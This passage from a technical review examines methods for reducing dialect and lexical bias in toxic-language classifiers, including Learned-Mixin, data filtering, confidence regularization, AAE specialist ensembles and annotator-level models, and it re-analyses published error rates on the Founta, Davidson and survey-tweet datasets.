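
Anand and colleagues suggest training on each annotator's individual labels instead of the majority vote. They trained a second model this way, and on posts that were hard for the ordinary model, it was more confident in the dissenting annotators' labels than in the majority's. They take this as evidence that the second model had learned from views that a majority vote discards.

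The result follows partly from the definition of "hard" as a confidence below 0.5. Two of the three datasets have only two labels, so the ordinary model already favored the dissenters' label for the hard posts in those datasets. A second model given the same text would tend to make the same prediction. The finding still matters for filtering. If the majority misread a tweet in AAE and one annotator understood it, the dissenting vote contains the information that a developer needs, but neither AFLite nor a map based on majority labels uses it.

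Anand and colleagues used data maps to study disagreement and did not filter the data or measure bias against any group. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Zhou's filtering experiment on toxic language with a newer model. A developer who wants to try it should draw the map with the model they plan to deploy, because examples that are hard for RoBERTa-large may be easy for newer models. The method requires modest compute, since drawing a map takes one ordinary training run on the full data and each run on a filtered third takes about a third as long.

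## Training against a model that sees only the bias

Filtering removes tweets that are easy to predict, regardless of the reason. Learned-Mixin keeps every tweet, but the developer must specify the bias in advance. The developer builds a second model that uses only the suspected feature, such as the number of swear words, and trains the main classifier to learn the patterns that model misses.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced the method in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* for tasks such as answering questions about images. Zhou applied it to toxic language detection in three steps.

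1. Train the bias-only model. Zhou used a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, which saw either counts of listed words or the dialect model's four probabilities.
2. Fine-tune the main classifier, RoBERTa-large, on the full text. For each tweet, combine its prediction with the bias-only model's, measure the error of the combination, and adjust the main classifier to reduce it. The bias-only model stays fixed.
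3. Discard the bias-only model and use the main classifier alone.

### How the combination redirects learning

Let p be the main classifier's probabilities for the two labels and b the bias-only model's. The combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

Softmax rescales the results so they add up to one. The weight g(x) sets how much the bias-only model influences the prediction for tweet x. At g(x) = 0 the bias-only model has no influence, and at g(x) = 1 the formula multiplies the two models' probabilities.

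Suppose a tweet contains a swear word and the bias-only model gives b = (0.95 toxic, 0.05 non-toxic). If g is 1 and the main classifier gives (0.5, 0.5), the combined prediction is 0.95 toxic. The gradient is the difference between this prediction and the label (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic), and it determines how strongly the tweet pushes the main classifier's score up or down.

| Label | Push in ordinary training | Push with the bias-only model |
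|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.50 towards toxic | 0.05 towards toxic |
| Non-toxic | 0.50 towards non-toxic | 0.95 towards non-toxic |

If 95 of 100 tweets with that swear word are labelled toxic, the pushes in ordinary training add up to 45 towards toxic (95 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5), and the classifier quickly learns that the word signals a toxic tweet. With the bias-only model, the pushes add up to zero (95 × 0.05 − 5 × 0.95), so the classifier learns nothing from the word itself.

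Other words still get a net push. If "great" occurs in four of the harmless tweets and two of the toxic ones, the net push on it is 3.7 towards non-toxic, compared with 1 in ordinary training. The main classifier therefore learns mostly from whatever separates the few harmless tweets from the many toxic ones.

### The learned weight and the entropy penalty

Fixing g at 1 for every tweet gives a simpler method called product of experts. Multiplying the probabilities is justified if, among tweets with the same label, the swear words are unrelated to the rest of the text. That is rarely true of real tweets. In an enthusiastic film review, for example, the rest of the text shows that the swear word is weak evidence of toxicity.

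Clark and colleagues built a test of this problem from sentence pairs. In 80% of the training pairs, they added a marker that matched the correct label 90% of the time. In the other 20%, the marker was random, and a second marker showed whether the first was random. With g fixed at 1, the main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model wherever the marker was random. When used alone, the main model then assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the marker indicated, whereas an unbiased model would assign 33%.

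Learned-Mixin avoids this by learning g along with the rest of the main classifier:

g(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h))

Here h is the main classifier's last internal representation of the text and w is a learned list of weights. The formula keeps g positive, so the method cannot reverse the bias-only model's prediction. In the marker test, g settled near 0 where the marker was random and at about 1.9 elsewhere. Accuracy on data with a random marker was 75.8% with this method, compared with 71.9% with product of experts and 63.2% with no correction.

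A learned weight creates a new problem, because the main classifier can learn the bias itself and set g close to zero, which amounts to ordinary training. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues added an entropy penalty to the training loss:

R = α · H(softmax(g(x) · log b)), where H(z) = −Σ z<sub>j</sub> log z<sub>j</sub>

Entropy is highest when the two probabilities are equal, as they are when g = 0. For b = (0.95, 0.05), H is 0.69 at g = 0, 0.20 at g = 1 and 0.02 at g = 2, so a larger g reduces the penalty. In a reading comprehension task, adding the penalty raised the average g from 0.13 to 5.16.

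The size of α matters because a large g overcorrects. At g = 2, the bias-only model's 0.95 becomes 0.997. The 100 tweets with the swear word then add up to a push of 4.7 towards non-toxic, and the main classifier learns to treat the swear word as a sign that a tweet is harmless. Clark and colleagues used values of α from 0.005 to 2, depending on the task. They chose these values by performance on the test sets, which they acknowledge is an important caveat.

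### Results on the Founta dataset

Zhou trained one version against swear words alone and another against all three word groups.

| | Uncorrected | Against swear words | Against all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, swear words (ONI) | 64.72% | 43.74% | 44.55% |
| FPR, identity mentions (NOI) | 10.24% | 13.99% | 11.15% |
| Accuracy, whole test set | 94.21% | 89.65% | 90.44% |
| F1, whole test set | 92.33% | 85.59% | 86.94% |

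The version trained against swear words flagged about 90 of the roughly 205 harmless tweets with swear words in the test set, down from 133. No other correction in Zhou's comparison reduced these false flags nearly as much.

The number of toxic tweets it missed follows from its F1 on tweets with swear words, which fell from 97.34% to 87.87%. About 3,031 of these tweets are labelled toxic. If FP is the number of harmless ones flagged, the number of toxic ones caught is

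TP = F1 · (3,031 + FP) / (2 − F1)

By this calculation, the uncorrected classifier caught about 3,000 toxic tweets and missed 31, while the corrected one caught about 2,445 and missed 585. The corrected classifier therefore missed roughly 550 more toxic tweets to avoid 43 false alarms, or about 13 for each false alarm avoided. Clearing flagged swear-word tweets at random would have missed about 23 for each, so the corrected classifier did use the context, but not very well.

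The figure of 550 is an average over three runs that differed widely. The F1 on these tweets has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. A run with an F1 one standard deviation above the average would miss about 350 toxic tweets, and a run one standard deviation below it would miss about 800.

The correction also increased the total number of false alarms. Accuracy and F1 on the whole test set imply that the version trained against swear words flagged about 60 more harmless tweets than the uncorrected classifier. It flagged 43 fewer harmless tweets with swear words, so it must have flagged about 100 more without them.

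A likely reason is that the bias-only model also makes a prediction for tweets without swear words. About 18% of these tweets in the test set are labelled toxic, so a model that sees only swear words should give them b of about (0.18, 0.82). During training, this prediction already supplies the information that such tweets are usually harmless, so the main classifier has less need to learn it. For example, if g is 1 and the two models combined give a tweet a 30% chance of being toxic, the main classifier alone gives it 66% and flags it.

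This would also explain why false alarms rose from about 30 to 41 among the 293 harmless tweets that mention identities. Correcting for one group of words can therefore shift false alarms to people who don't use those words.

### Putting the bias-only model back

To check whether poor training caused the loss of accuracy, Zhou kept the bias-only model at test time. The two combinations reached 94.15% and 94.17% accuracy, almost the same as the uncorrected classifier. Training had minimised the combination's error, so it fits the annotators' labels well. The main classifier does badly alone because it lacks the part of the prediction that the bias-only model supplied.

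The result also shows how closely the test labels correlate with the swear words. A classifier that stops using these words as evidence will lose accuracy on this test set even if it captures the tweets' meaning better.

The 550 missed tweets probably include both abuse and mislabelled harmless tweets, but Zhou does not report reading a sample to estimate the proportions.

Lu and colleagues give an example of each outcome from their Learned-Mixin classifier. It correctly cleared a tweet telling someone not to pay for other people's "bullsh\*t", which the uncorrected classifier had flagged. But it cleared another tweet, labelled toxic, in which the writer calls an ex ugly and talks of beating them.

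Restoring the bias-only model would probably restore the bias too, so it is not a remedy. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) tried this in *Mind the Trade-off*, using product of experts on sentence pairs. Accuracy on ordinary test data returned to its original level, but performance on pairs designed to expose the bias became poor again.

Some loss may be unavoidable when the biased feature is also real evidence. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to a label, such as punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as "not". A good model should ignore the first kind, but even an ideal one has to use the second. Swear words are mostly of the second kind. The developer wants a classifier that interprets them in context, but Learned-Mixin rewards one that doesn't use them.

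### Why the bias-only model has to be strong

Zhou did not train separate versions against identity mentions or slurs, because the bias-only models for those groups reached only 63% and 67% accuracy. Since 63% of the tweets are non-toxic, a model that called every tweet non-toxic would also score 63%. By contrast, flagging every tweet with a swear word would be correct about 85% of the time.

The bias-only model predicts toxicity poorly from identity mentions because about half of the test tweets that contain them are toxic, which corresponds to b of roughly (0.51, 0.49). Toxic and non-toxic labels then influence the main classifier nearly equally, as in ordinary training, so the correction has almost no effect.

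Nearly all tweets that contain slurs are labelled toxic, but slurs are so rare that even a model that used them perfectly would gain only about four points in overall accuracy. On tweets with slurs, b could still favour the toxic label as strongly as it does for swear words, so low overall accuracy is a poor reason to rule the method out for slurs. A better reason is that so few harmless tweets contain them. The version trained against all three groups flagged 10 of the 14 harmless tweets with slurs in the test set instead of 12, and missed about 15 more of the 539 toxic ones.

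The dialect version had little effect. The FPR on AAE tweets fell from 16.84% to 16.07%, about three tweets out of 394, and F1 hardly changed (92.26%). Dialect probabilities predict toxicity less well than swear words do, so the bias-only model could learn less from them. It also saw no words, so if the classifier flags AAE tweets largely because of words such as "ass", the bias-only model cannot capture much of that association.

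Garg and colleagues repeated the dialect experiment and found a larger drop on the Founta dataset, where the share of harmless AAE tweets flagged fell from 11.5% to 7.5%. But a classifier trained on a random third of the data reached 5.8%, so the drop is weak evidence for the method. With the method, the rate for white-aligned tweets also fell, from 4.0% to 2.8%, so harmless AAE tweets were still nearly three times as likely to be flagged.

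The method did not help on smaller datasets. On the Waseem and Hovy dataset of racist and sexist tweets, Garg and colleagues found that the AAE rate stayed at 2.4%. On the Davidson dataset, it rose from 0.9% to 30.8%. That result is hard to interpret because their uncorrected classifier flagged only 1.5% of the AAE tweets, while annotators had labelled 98% of them offensive or hateful. Garg and colleagues may have counted only hate speech as toxic.

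Zhou's own results on the Davidson dataset are too imprecise to settle the matter. The FPR for swear words rose from 63.64% to 72.73% in the version trained against all three word groups. These percentages are consistent with 7 and 8 tweets out of 11, so the increase could be a single tweet. The dialect version lowered the FPR for AAE tweets from 24.76% to 22.86%, consistent with 26 and 24 tweets out of 105.

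### Later tests on toxic tweets

Lu and colleagues retrained Learned-Mixin on the Founta dataset with the same word list and, by their account, Zhou's settings. They also tested their own alternative, which keeps the bias-only model. One branch of their system takes the sentence as input, another takes only the listed words, and a third takes both together. To classify a tweet, the system computes the combined score and subtracts the score that the listed words would produce without context. This is meant to remove a swear word's direct effect while keeping what it contributes in combination with the rest of the sentence.

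The table applies the same F1 calculation to all of these classifiers, which use RoBERTa-large. The numbers of missed tweets are approximate.

| Correction | Harmless swear-word tweets flagged (of 205) | Toxic swear-word tweets missed (of 3,031) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 133 | 31 |
| Learned-Mixin against swear words (Zhou) | 90 | 585 |
| Learned-Mixin against all groups (Zhou) | 91 | 455 |
| Learned-Mixin, retrained (Lu and colleagues) | 115 | 71 |
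| Subtracting the words' direct effect (Lu and colleagues) | 120 | 38 |

The retrained version avoided 18 false alarms and missed about 40 more toxic tweets, a much milder tradeoff than Zhou's. A smaller α would produce this pattern, since it allows a smaller g and a weaker correction. A developer should therefore try several values of α and compare the errors at each, because a single result is weak evidence of what the method can do.

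The retrained classifier was still only 91.67% accurate overall, making about 330 more errors than the uncorrected classifier. Only about 20 of these extra errors were in tweets with swear words. Most of the rest seem to be false alarms, as one would expect if the discarded model had been supplying the information that tweets without swear words are usually harmless.

Subtracting the direct effect avoided 13 false alarms but made the model miss about seven more toxic tweets, and overall accuracy stayed at 94.15%. This is the best trade-off in the table, although the model still flagged 120 of the 205 harmless tweets.

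Chuang and colleagues used a different method, called invariant rationalization. One network selects words from each tweet, and two classifiers predict the tweet's label from those words. One classifier also receives the tweet's word group or dialect. The first network learns to select words for which this extra information does not improve the prediction. With RoBERTa-base, a smaller model, the version that used dialect groups lowered the FPR from 63.4% to 57.9% for swear words and from 16.9% to 14.0% for AAE. Overall F1 fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%.

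Chuang and colleagues also tried deleting every listed word before training and testing. This raised the false positive rate for identity mentions from 8.4% to 18.3%. They suspect that no list can cover all the words that carry the bias.

For tweets with identity mentions, the newer methods mostly exchange false alarms for missed toxic tweets. Subtracting the direct effect reduced false alarms from 30 to 11, but the model missed about 31 more of the 309 toxic tweets. Invariant rationalization reduced false alarms from about 25 to 10, but the model missed about 35 more toxic tweets. Overall F1 barely reflects this because fewer than 5% of the test tweets contain identity mentions.

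### Product of experts and confidence regularization

Product of experts is simpler to set up because it needs no learned weight or penalty. Researchers still use it outside toxicity detection, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). The bias-only model shrinks the updates from examples it already predicts well, as *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) explains.

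Those examples may still be useful. *Guide the Learner* (2023) points out that a correct prediction by the bias-only model does not prove that an example is biased. A tweet containing both a threat and a swear word could teach the classifier to recognise threats, but in the worked example above it would get only a tenth of its normal weight. Clark and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their methods effectively reduce the amount of training data.

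Utama and colleagues designed confidence regularization to avoid this loss. The developer first trains an ordinary classifier, called the teacher, and records its probabilities t<sub>j</sub> for each training example. A bias-only model gives the correct label a probability β. The developer then softens the teacher's probabilities:

s<sub>j</sub> = t<sub>j</sub><sup>(1−β)</sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> t<sub>k</sub><sup>(1−β)</sup>

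A new classifier of the same kind learns to reproduce s instead of the original labels. If the teacher gives a toxic tweet with a swear word a 98% chance of being toxic and β is 0.95, the new target is 55%. The new classifier still learns to label the tweet toxic, but with little confidence. When β is close to zero, the target nearly equals the teacher's prediction.

On sentence pairs, this raised accuracy on the examples designed to expose the bias from 61.1% to 69.1% and left accuracy on ordinary test data at 84.3%. Product of experts reached about the same accuracy on the bias-exposing examples (69.2%) but lost 1.6 points on ordinary test data. Learned-Mixin reached 64.9% on the bias-exposing examples, although Utama and colleagues used a default penalty weight because they had no suitable data to tune it.

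Confidence regularization will probably help less on toxic tweets. It worked poorly on a dataset of duplicate questions in which the bias-only model could solve almost 80% of the training examples. Accuracy on the test questions that exposed the bias rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%, while product of experts reached 49.9%. In the Founta dataset, swear words alone give the right label for about 85% of tweets, so confidence regularization would likewise make most of the training targets less certain.

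The other reason is that the targets come from the teacher. If the teacher gives a harmless tweet with a swear word a 90% chance of being toxic and β is 0.05, the new target is still 89%. The method would then pass on the mistake it is meant to correct. How often this happens depends on how well the teacher fits the labels of its training tweets. No study appears to have tested confidence regularization on toxicity data.

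The method still depends on a well-chosen bias-only model. *Think Twice* (2023), a study of question answering, found the method highly sensitive to that choice and had to rescale the bias-only model's predictions. A classifier can also retain the bias internally even when its output is less biased. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) examined several methods, including product of experts and confidence regularization, and found that the biased feature can become easier to extract from a model's internal representations after the correction. A developer who later fine-tunes a corrected classifier on new tweets should therefore measure its false positive rates again.

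## Combining a general classifier with a dialect specialist

In a specialist ensemble, a second model can overrule the first on certain tweets, and both stay in use after training, whereas Learned-Mixin discards its second model. Halevy and colleagues built a specialist ensemble for African American English (AAE). They reasoned that a model trained on a lot of ordinary AAE should be better at distinguishing abuse from everyday talk, much as human annotators judged AAE tweets more leniently once they knew the dialect.

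### How a tweet moves through the system

The general classifier is BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on the whole dataset. The specialist also starts as BERT. Halevy and colleagues first trained it to fill in hidden words in unlabelled tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' African American collection, then fine-tuned it on the AAE tweets in the labelled training data. They use Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model to select which tweets go to the specialist.

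Suppose someone posts "his ass stay late to everything" (an invented example). The general classifier flags the post because "ass" appears mostly in toxic-labelled tweets in its training data. The dialect model then estimates the AAE proportion at 75%, which is above the 60% threshold, so the specialist makes the final decision. If the general classifier had not flagged the post, or the dialect model had estimated 55%, the general classifier's decision would have stood.

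The system therefore flags an AAE tweet only when both classifiers classify it as toxic. The specialist can remove flags but not add them, so adding it to a given general classifier can only lower the AAE false positive rate (FPR) and increase the number of missed toxic tweets, or leave either unchanged. This would be true even if the specialist's decisions were random, so a useful specialist has to remove flags mostly from harmless tweets.

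### Results over ten training runs

Halevy and colleagues tested the ensemble on the Founta and Davidson datasets and on two combinations of these with smaller Twitter collections. Offensive, abusive and hateful tweets all count as positive in the combined toxic data, but only hateful, racist or sexist tweets do in the combined hate data. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Data | Classifier | FPR, AAE | Positive AAE tweets missed | F1, all tweets |
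|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | General alone | 22.9% | 0.1% | 89.6% |
| | Ensemble | 18.3% | 1.6% | 89.6% |
| Davidson | General alone | 30.8% | 0.2% | 97.9% |
| | Ensemble | 26.2% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Combined toxic | General alone | 30.0% | 0.8% | 89.0% |
| | Ensemble | 27.7% | 1.6% | 88.7% |
| Combined hate | General alone | 3.5% | 52.4% | 52.2% |
| | Ensemble | 0.8% | 79.5% | 51.6% |

The Founta test set has about 17 non-toxic AAE tweets and 100 toxic ones. In an average run, the ensemble avoided 0.8 false alarms and missed 1.5 more toxic tweets. Removing the same number of flags at random would have avoided only about 0.1 false alarms, so the specialist seemed to pick out harmless tweets. The results varied little between runs, so luck in training is an unlikely explanation. But every run used the same 17 tweets, and one or two borderline cases could account for the whole gain. On the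 combined toxic data, which had about 26 non-toxic AAE tweets, the gain was also less than one tweet per run.

The combined hate data gives a larger test, with roughly 560 non-hateful AAE tweets and 50 hateful ones. The ensemble avoided about 15 false alarms but missed about 14 more hateful tweets. Removing the same number of flags at random would have avoided about 13 false alarms and missed about 16 more hateful tweets, so the specialist was barely better than chance at choosing which flags to remove.

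The balance of labels in the specialist's training data probably explains much of this. The specialist rarely cleared a flagged tweet when trained on the combined toxic data, where 94% of AAE tweets are labelled toxic. It cleared about two thirds of the flagged AAE tweets when trained on the combined hate data, where only 8% are labelled hateful.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the specialist's effect. Tweets in Standard American English never reach the specialist, so their error rates should be the same with and without it, yet their FPR on the combined toxic data rose from 4.6% to 5.2%. The general classifier in the ensemble must therefore differ somewhat from the one tested alone, and that difference may account for part of the change on AAE tweets. Testing the same general classifier with and without the specialist would remove this difference. Replacing the specialist with an ordinary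 second BERT would show whether the extra training on AAE text helped.

### Does a higher miss rate mean less bias?

Halevy and colleagues take the rise in missed toxic AAE tweets as evidence of unlearned bias. They cite the 17 misclassified tweets, six of which they judged mislabelled. Annotators had labelled one of the six toxic, although it was about growing up in the ghetto and eating cottage cheese three times a day. The ensemble flagged another, a string of insults about someone's mental illness that annotators had labelled non-toxic.

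These tweets show that the labels contain errors, but not that the specialist corrected them. The 17 tweets appear to come from the combined toxic data, where the general classifier alone misses about five toxic-labelled AAE tweets per run. About half of the ensemble's ten misses may therefore never have reached the specialist.

Halevy and colleagues trace only three of the ten through the ensemble, all abusive tweets that the dialect model mistook for AAE. The general classifier flagged two of these, but the specialist wrongly cleared both, and these are the only cases where the specialist's contribution is known. Both tweets were hostile to Black people, and one imitated AAE to mock a "colored reverend". A dialect detector that relies on spelling and vocabulary can mistake a racist parody for the real dialect.

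Raising the threshold to 80% would have kept all three tweets away from the specialist. But only seven tweets in the Founta test set would then count as AAE, compared with 117 at the lower threshold, so the specialist would almost never be used.

The remaining false alarms show that the specialist failed to learn some harmless uses of profanity and slurs. One tweet it flagged described "bad ass" children riding bikes, and another used "y'all n\*ggas" to mean "you guys". Four others contained the n-word, "b\*tch" or "hoe" in banter or complaints.

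The specialist's labels are a likely cause. The Founta training split contains about 1,000 AAE tweets, only about 160 of them labelled non-toxic. Unlabelled tweets can teach a model how AAE speakers use a word, but fine-tuning then teaches it that annotators usually called that word toxic. Relabelling the specialist's training data first would be sensible, since there are so few tweets to review.

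Even with better labels, the platform would have to run a dialect detector on users' posts, which means collecting a rough proxy for race. Running it only on flagged posts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The detector's false positives and false negatives both matter. For example, a harmless AAE tweet that scores below the threshold gets no second check.

### Explanation regularization and MinDiff

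Halevy and colleagues also tested two methods that change how a single classifier is trained and don't need a dialect detector once the classifier is in use.

Explanation regularization penalises a classifier for relying on listed words. During training, the developer hides a listed word, measures how much the prediction changes, and adds a penalty that grows with the change:

L = L<sub>task</sub> + α · L<sub>words</sub>

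Here L<sub>task</sub> is the ordinary training error, L<sub>words</sub> measures the influence of the listed words, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Halevy and colleagues targeted the n-word and AAE constructions such as "his ass". They tried occlusion, which only hides the word, and a version that also varies the words around it.

Occlusion lowered the AAE FPR on the Founta dataset from 22.9% to 20.6%, a difference of less than half a tweet. F1 hardly changed, at 89.5%. On the combined toxic data, the FPR rose from 30.0% to 39.2% with occlusion and to 31.9% with the other version. On the combined hate data, both versions lowered F1 from 52.2% to below 40%.

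The method looks more promising for identity mentions. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, penalised classifiers for relying on words for race, gender and religion. Across several ways of measuring a word's influence, the penalty consistently narrowed the gaps between groups in the share of toxic comments missed, usually with little loss of accuracy. However, they chose the penalty separately for each fairness measure, so a single classifier may not achieve all the improvements. They also excluded comments with slurs, so they did not test the method on reclaimed slurs.

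MinDiff, the penalty on score differences between dialects, lowered the FPR on the Founta dataset mainly by missing toxic tweets. On the combined hate data, the averages and standard deviations are consistent with six classifiers that flagged every AAE tweet and four that flagged none. A classifier that flags everything or nothing treats the dialects equally but is useless for moderation. Training failed in this setup, so the results are weak evidence of how MinDiff would perform when it trains properly.

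### Keeping annotators' judgements separate

A developer can also keep several judgements without detecting dialect by predicting how each annotator would label a post. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with at least three labels per post.

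One study compared a classifier trained on the annotators' majority vote with two alternatives. The first used 18 separate classifiers, one for each annotator. The second used a single BERT model with 18 output layers, so every annotator's labels helped train the shared part. Both alternatives took a majority vote of the 18 predictions.

| Design | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
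| Trained on majority votes | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3% | 20.5 minutes |
| 18 separate classifiers | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5% | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared model, 18 outputs | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 22.3 minutes |

The separate classifiers probably did worse because some annotators had labelled too few posts. The shared model avoided this problem and needed almost no extra resources.

The shared model and the majority-vote classifier disagreed on 1,945 posts. Based on the breakdown by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, the shared model made about 890 fewer false alarms and missed about 290 more hateful posts. Many of the false alarms it corrected contained slurs or names of social groups, which suggests less lexical bias. But the researchers did not compute error rates by group, and part of the change is again due to the model being less likely to flag posts in general.

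The separate outputs also show when a decision is doubtful. Disagreement is measured as v(1 − v), where v is the share of predicted votes for "hateful". It is zero when all the votes agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. Disagreement averaged 0.199 for false alarms and 0.040 for posts correctly left unflagged. A platform could catch many of the false alarms by sending posts with split votes to human moderators.

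Modeling annotators in groups may work better when there are many of them. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree and models each cluster, which classified better than using majority labels or one model per annotator. A cluster of annotators who understand AAE could preserve their reading of a tweet, but a final majority vote could still overrule it. If no annotator understands the dialect, neither approach can make up for this.

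Developers can also divide the work by the group a post is about. Gupta, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Same Same, But Different*, compared models that do this on comments about men and women. Separate classifiers caught about 24% of the toxic comments about each group. A shared model with a branch per group caught only 4% for men and 3% for women, because its training labels marked comments that were toxic towards men as non-toxic for the women's branch. When the researchers trained each branch only on comments about its own group, the model caught 29% and 31%. Its false alarm rate was between 4% and 5%, slightly above the separate classifiers' rate of about 3%.

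In this design, an AAE specialist would share layers with the general classifier, which could help because the specialist has little training data of its own. The design would still require identifying the dialect of each post, just as Gupta and colleagues' model requires identifying which group a comment is about.

### Panels of language models

Recent ensembles combine answers from language models, sometimes by prompting the same model to judge from several perspectives. In *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026) tried to predict how annotators from eight groups, defined by race and gender, would rate a post. They gave each model four prompts, three of which described the group's perspective in different ways. A small classifier then turned the four yes-or-no answers into one prediction.

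The test covered eight models and eight groups. The combination was significantly better than the prompt with no group description in 58 of the 64 cases and never significantly worse. It was significantly better with all eight models for Black women, but with only three for Hispanic women. Differences in performance between groups remained with every method. The test measures how well a model predicts a group's opinions, not how fairly it treats posts written by that group.

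The system in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) resembles the dialect ensemble more closely. One language model moderates texts and, when uncertain, queries a second model that has background from Wikipedia about the group a text targets. Unlike Halevy and colleagues' specialist, the second model can turn an unflagged text into a flagged one.

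On texts about Muslims, the system caught 79% of the hateful examples, compared with 56% when the same model only reasoned step by step. Both cleared 98% of the harmless ones. On texts about Black people, the results were similar, with the system catching 80% and clearing 93%, while step-by-step reasoning caught 82% and cleared 90%. Each group had only 100 test texts, and the texts were about minorities, so the results are weak evidence about posts in AAE.

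Averaging ratings from different models can cancel errors in opposite directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that averaging three models' toxicity ratings, with prompts and scales allowed to vary, reduced their average deviation from human ratings by 34.6%. They did not measure this by group, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share. In Törnberg's test, 18 of 19 models called the AAE versions of messages toxic more often, so averaging those models' ratings would keep most of the bias. Training may bias many models in the same direction, since Mire and colleagues found that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English even when the user writes in AAE.

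Majority voting is particularly ill-suited to reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested language models and moderation systems on a collection in which about 59% of the slurs were reclaimed. Only two of the tested configurations were more accurate than always answering "reclaimed". Majority voting helps when the systems are usually right and make different mistakes, but most of these systems were not usually right.

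## Testing whether a correction holds on other data

A classifier can score well on its own test set by learning patterns that come from how that dataset was collected and labelled. Zhou therefore tested the corrected classifiers on two other datasets, one of tweets whose writers' race is known and one of toxic sentences with almost no swear words. Zhou also repeated part of the experiment on the Davidson dataset.

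### Tweets by authors of known race

Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar collected 5.4 million tweets for *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text* (2018) from 4,132 survey participants who had reported their race or ethnicity. The participants included 3,184 white and 374 African American people. Zhou drew 12,000 of the tweets at random and compared the share of African American users' tweets that each classifier flagged with the share for white users. The racial gap is the first share minus the second, and the ratio is the first divided by the second.

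| Classifier | African American authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | Ratio | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 12.61% | 7.24% | 1.74 | 5.37 |
| Relabeled | 10.60% | 6.93% | 1.53 | 3.67 |
| Learned-Mixin against dialect | 12.55% | 7.50% | 1.67 | 5.06 |
| AFLite | 11.64% | 7.32% | 1.59 | 4.33 |
| Hard | 11.67% | 6.36% | 1.84 | 5.31 |
| Ambiguous | 12.17% | 6.75% | 1.80 | 5.42 |
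| Easy | 16.30% | 8.46% | 1.94 | 7.83 |
| Random third | 13.24% | 8.28% | 1.60 | 4.96 |

Relabeling gave the smallest gap and the smallest ratio between the flag rates for African American and white authors' tweets. It reduced flags by 16% for African American authors and by 4% for white authors, so it narrowed the disparity as well as reducing flags overall.

AFLite has the next smallest gap, but its ratio is almost the same as the random third's. The AFLite classifier flagged about 12% fewer tweets from each group than the random third's classifier did. When flagging rates fall by the same proportion in both groups, the gap in percentage points shrinks but the ratio stays the same, so a developer should always look at the ratio as well. Learned-Mixin did slightly worse than the random third on both measures.

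These differences are based on few tweets. If the sample has the same mix of authors as the survey, about 1,100 of the 12,000 tweets are by African Americans. The uncorrected classifier's gap then has a 95% interval of about 3.3 to 7.4 points, which contains every other gap in the table except the easy subset's. After relabeling, the classifier flagged about 22 fewer tweets by African American authors, and relabeling's lead over AFLite is about 11 tweets. A paired test could give a firmer answer. Zhou gives no standard deviations for the results on this data.

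The tweets have no toxicity labels. Zhou assumes that people of all races are equally likely to write toxic tweets. If so, an unbiased classifier would have a gap of zero and a ratio of 1. If the true rates differ, the right gap is not zero and can't be calculated from these data. The ranking of the classifiers depends less on this assumption, but a classifier could still narrow the gap by missing abusive tweets. Speakers of African American English (AAE) could check this by reading the tweets on which the uncorrected and relabeled classifiers disagree.

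Training on the hard subset reduced the false positive rate (FPR) on AAE tweets in the Founta test set from 16.84% to 13.71%, but in the survey tweets the gap in flagging rates between African American and white authors hardly changed, and the ratio rose. This is partly because the classifier trained on hard tweets flags less in general, so its FPR on the Founta test set fell for other tweets as well as for AAE tweets. In the survey tweets, it flagged 12% fewer tweets by white authors but only 7% fewer by African American authors, which raised the ratio.

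The FPR also leaves out harmless AAE tweets that annotators labelled toxic, whereas the racial gap includes tweets like these. Unlike filtering, relabeling corrects some of those labels, which would explain why only relabeling did clearly better than the random third on both measures.

Many of the African American authors' tweets are presumably in mainstream English, and a correction aimed at AAE may do little for them.

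### Toxic sentences without swear words

A classifier that relies on swear words also misses abuse that contains none. To test for this, Zhou used 3,000 sentences that people had written for *Build It Break It Fix It for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019). Of these, 300 are toxic, and almost none of those 300 contain a swear word. One example is "Cheese is made by french people who smell".

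Both versions of Learned-Mixin for word bias scored a higher F1 than the uncorrected classifier, but the filtered classifiers did not. Every classifier did poorly. Zhou suggests that training on only a third of the data may have lowered the filtered classifiers' scores.

Another possible reason is that some classifiers flag text without swear words more readily than others. On the Founta test set, the version of Learned-Mixin trained to rely less on swear words flagged more harmless tweets without them than the uncorrected classifier did, while the classifier trained on hard tweets flagged fewer tweets overall. In a test where the toxic sentences contain almost no swear words, flagging more text without them can raise F1 even if the classifier is no better at telling toxic sentences from harmless ones.

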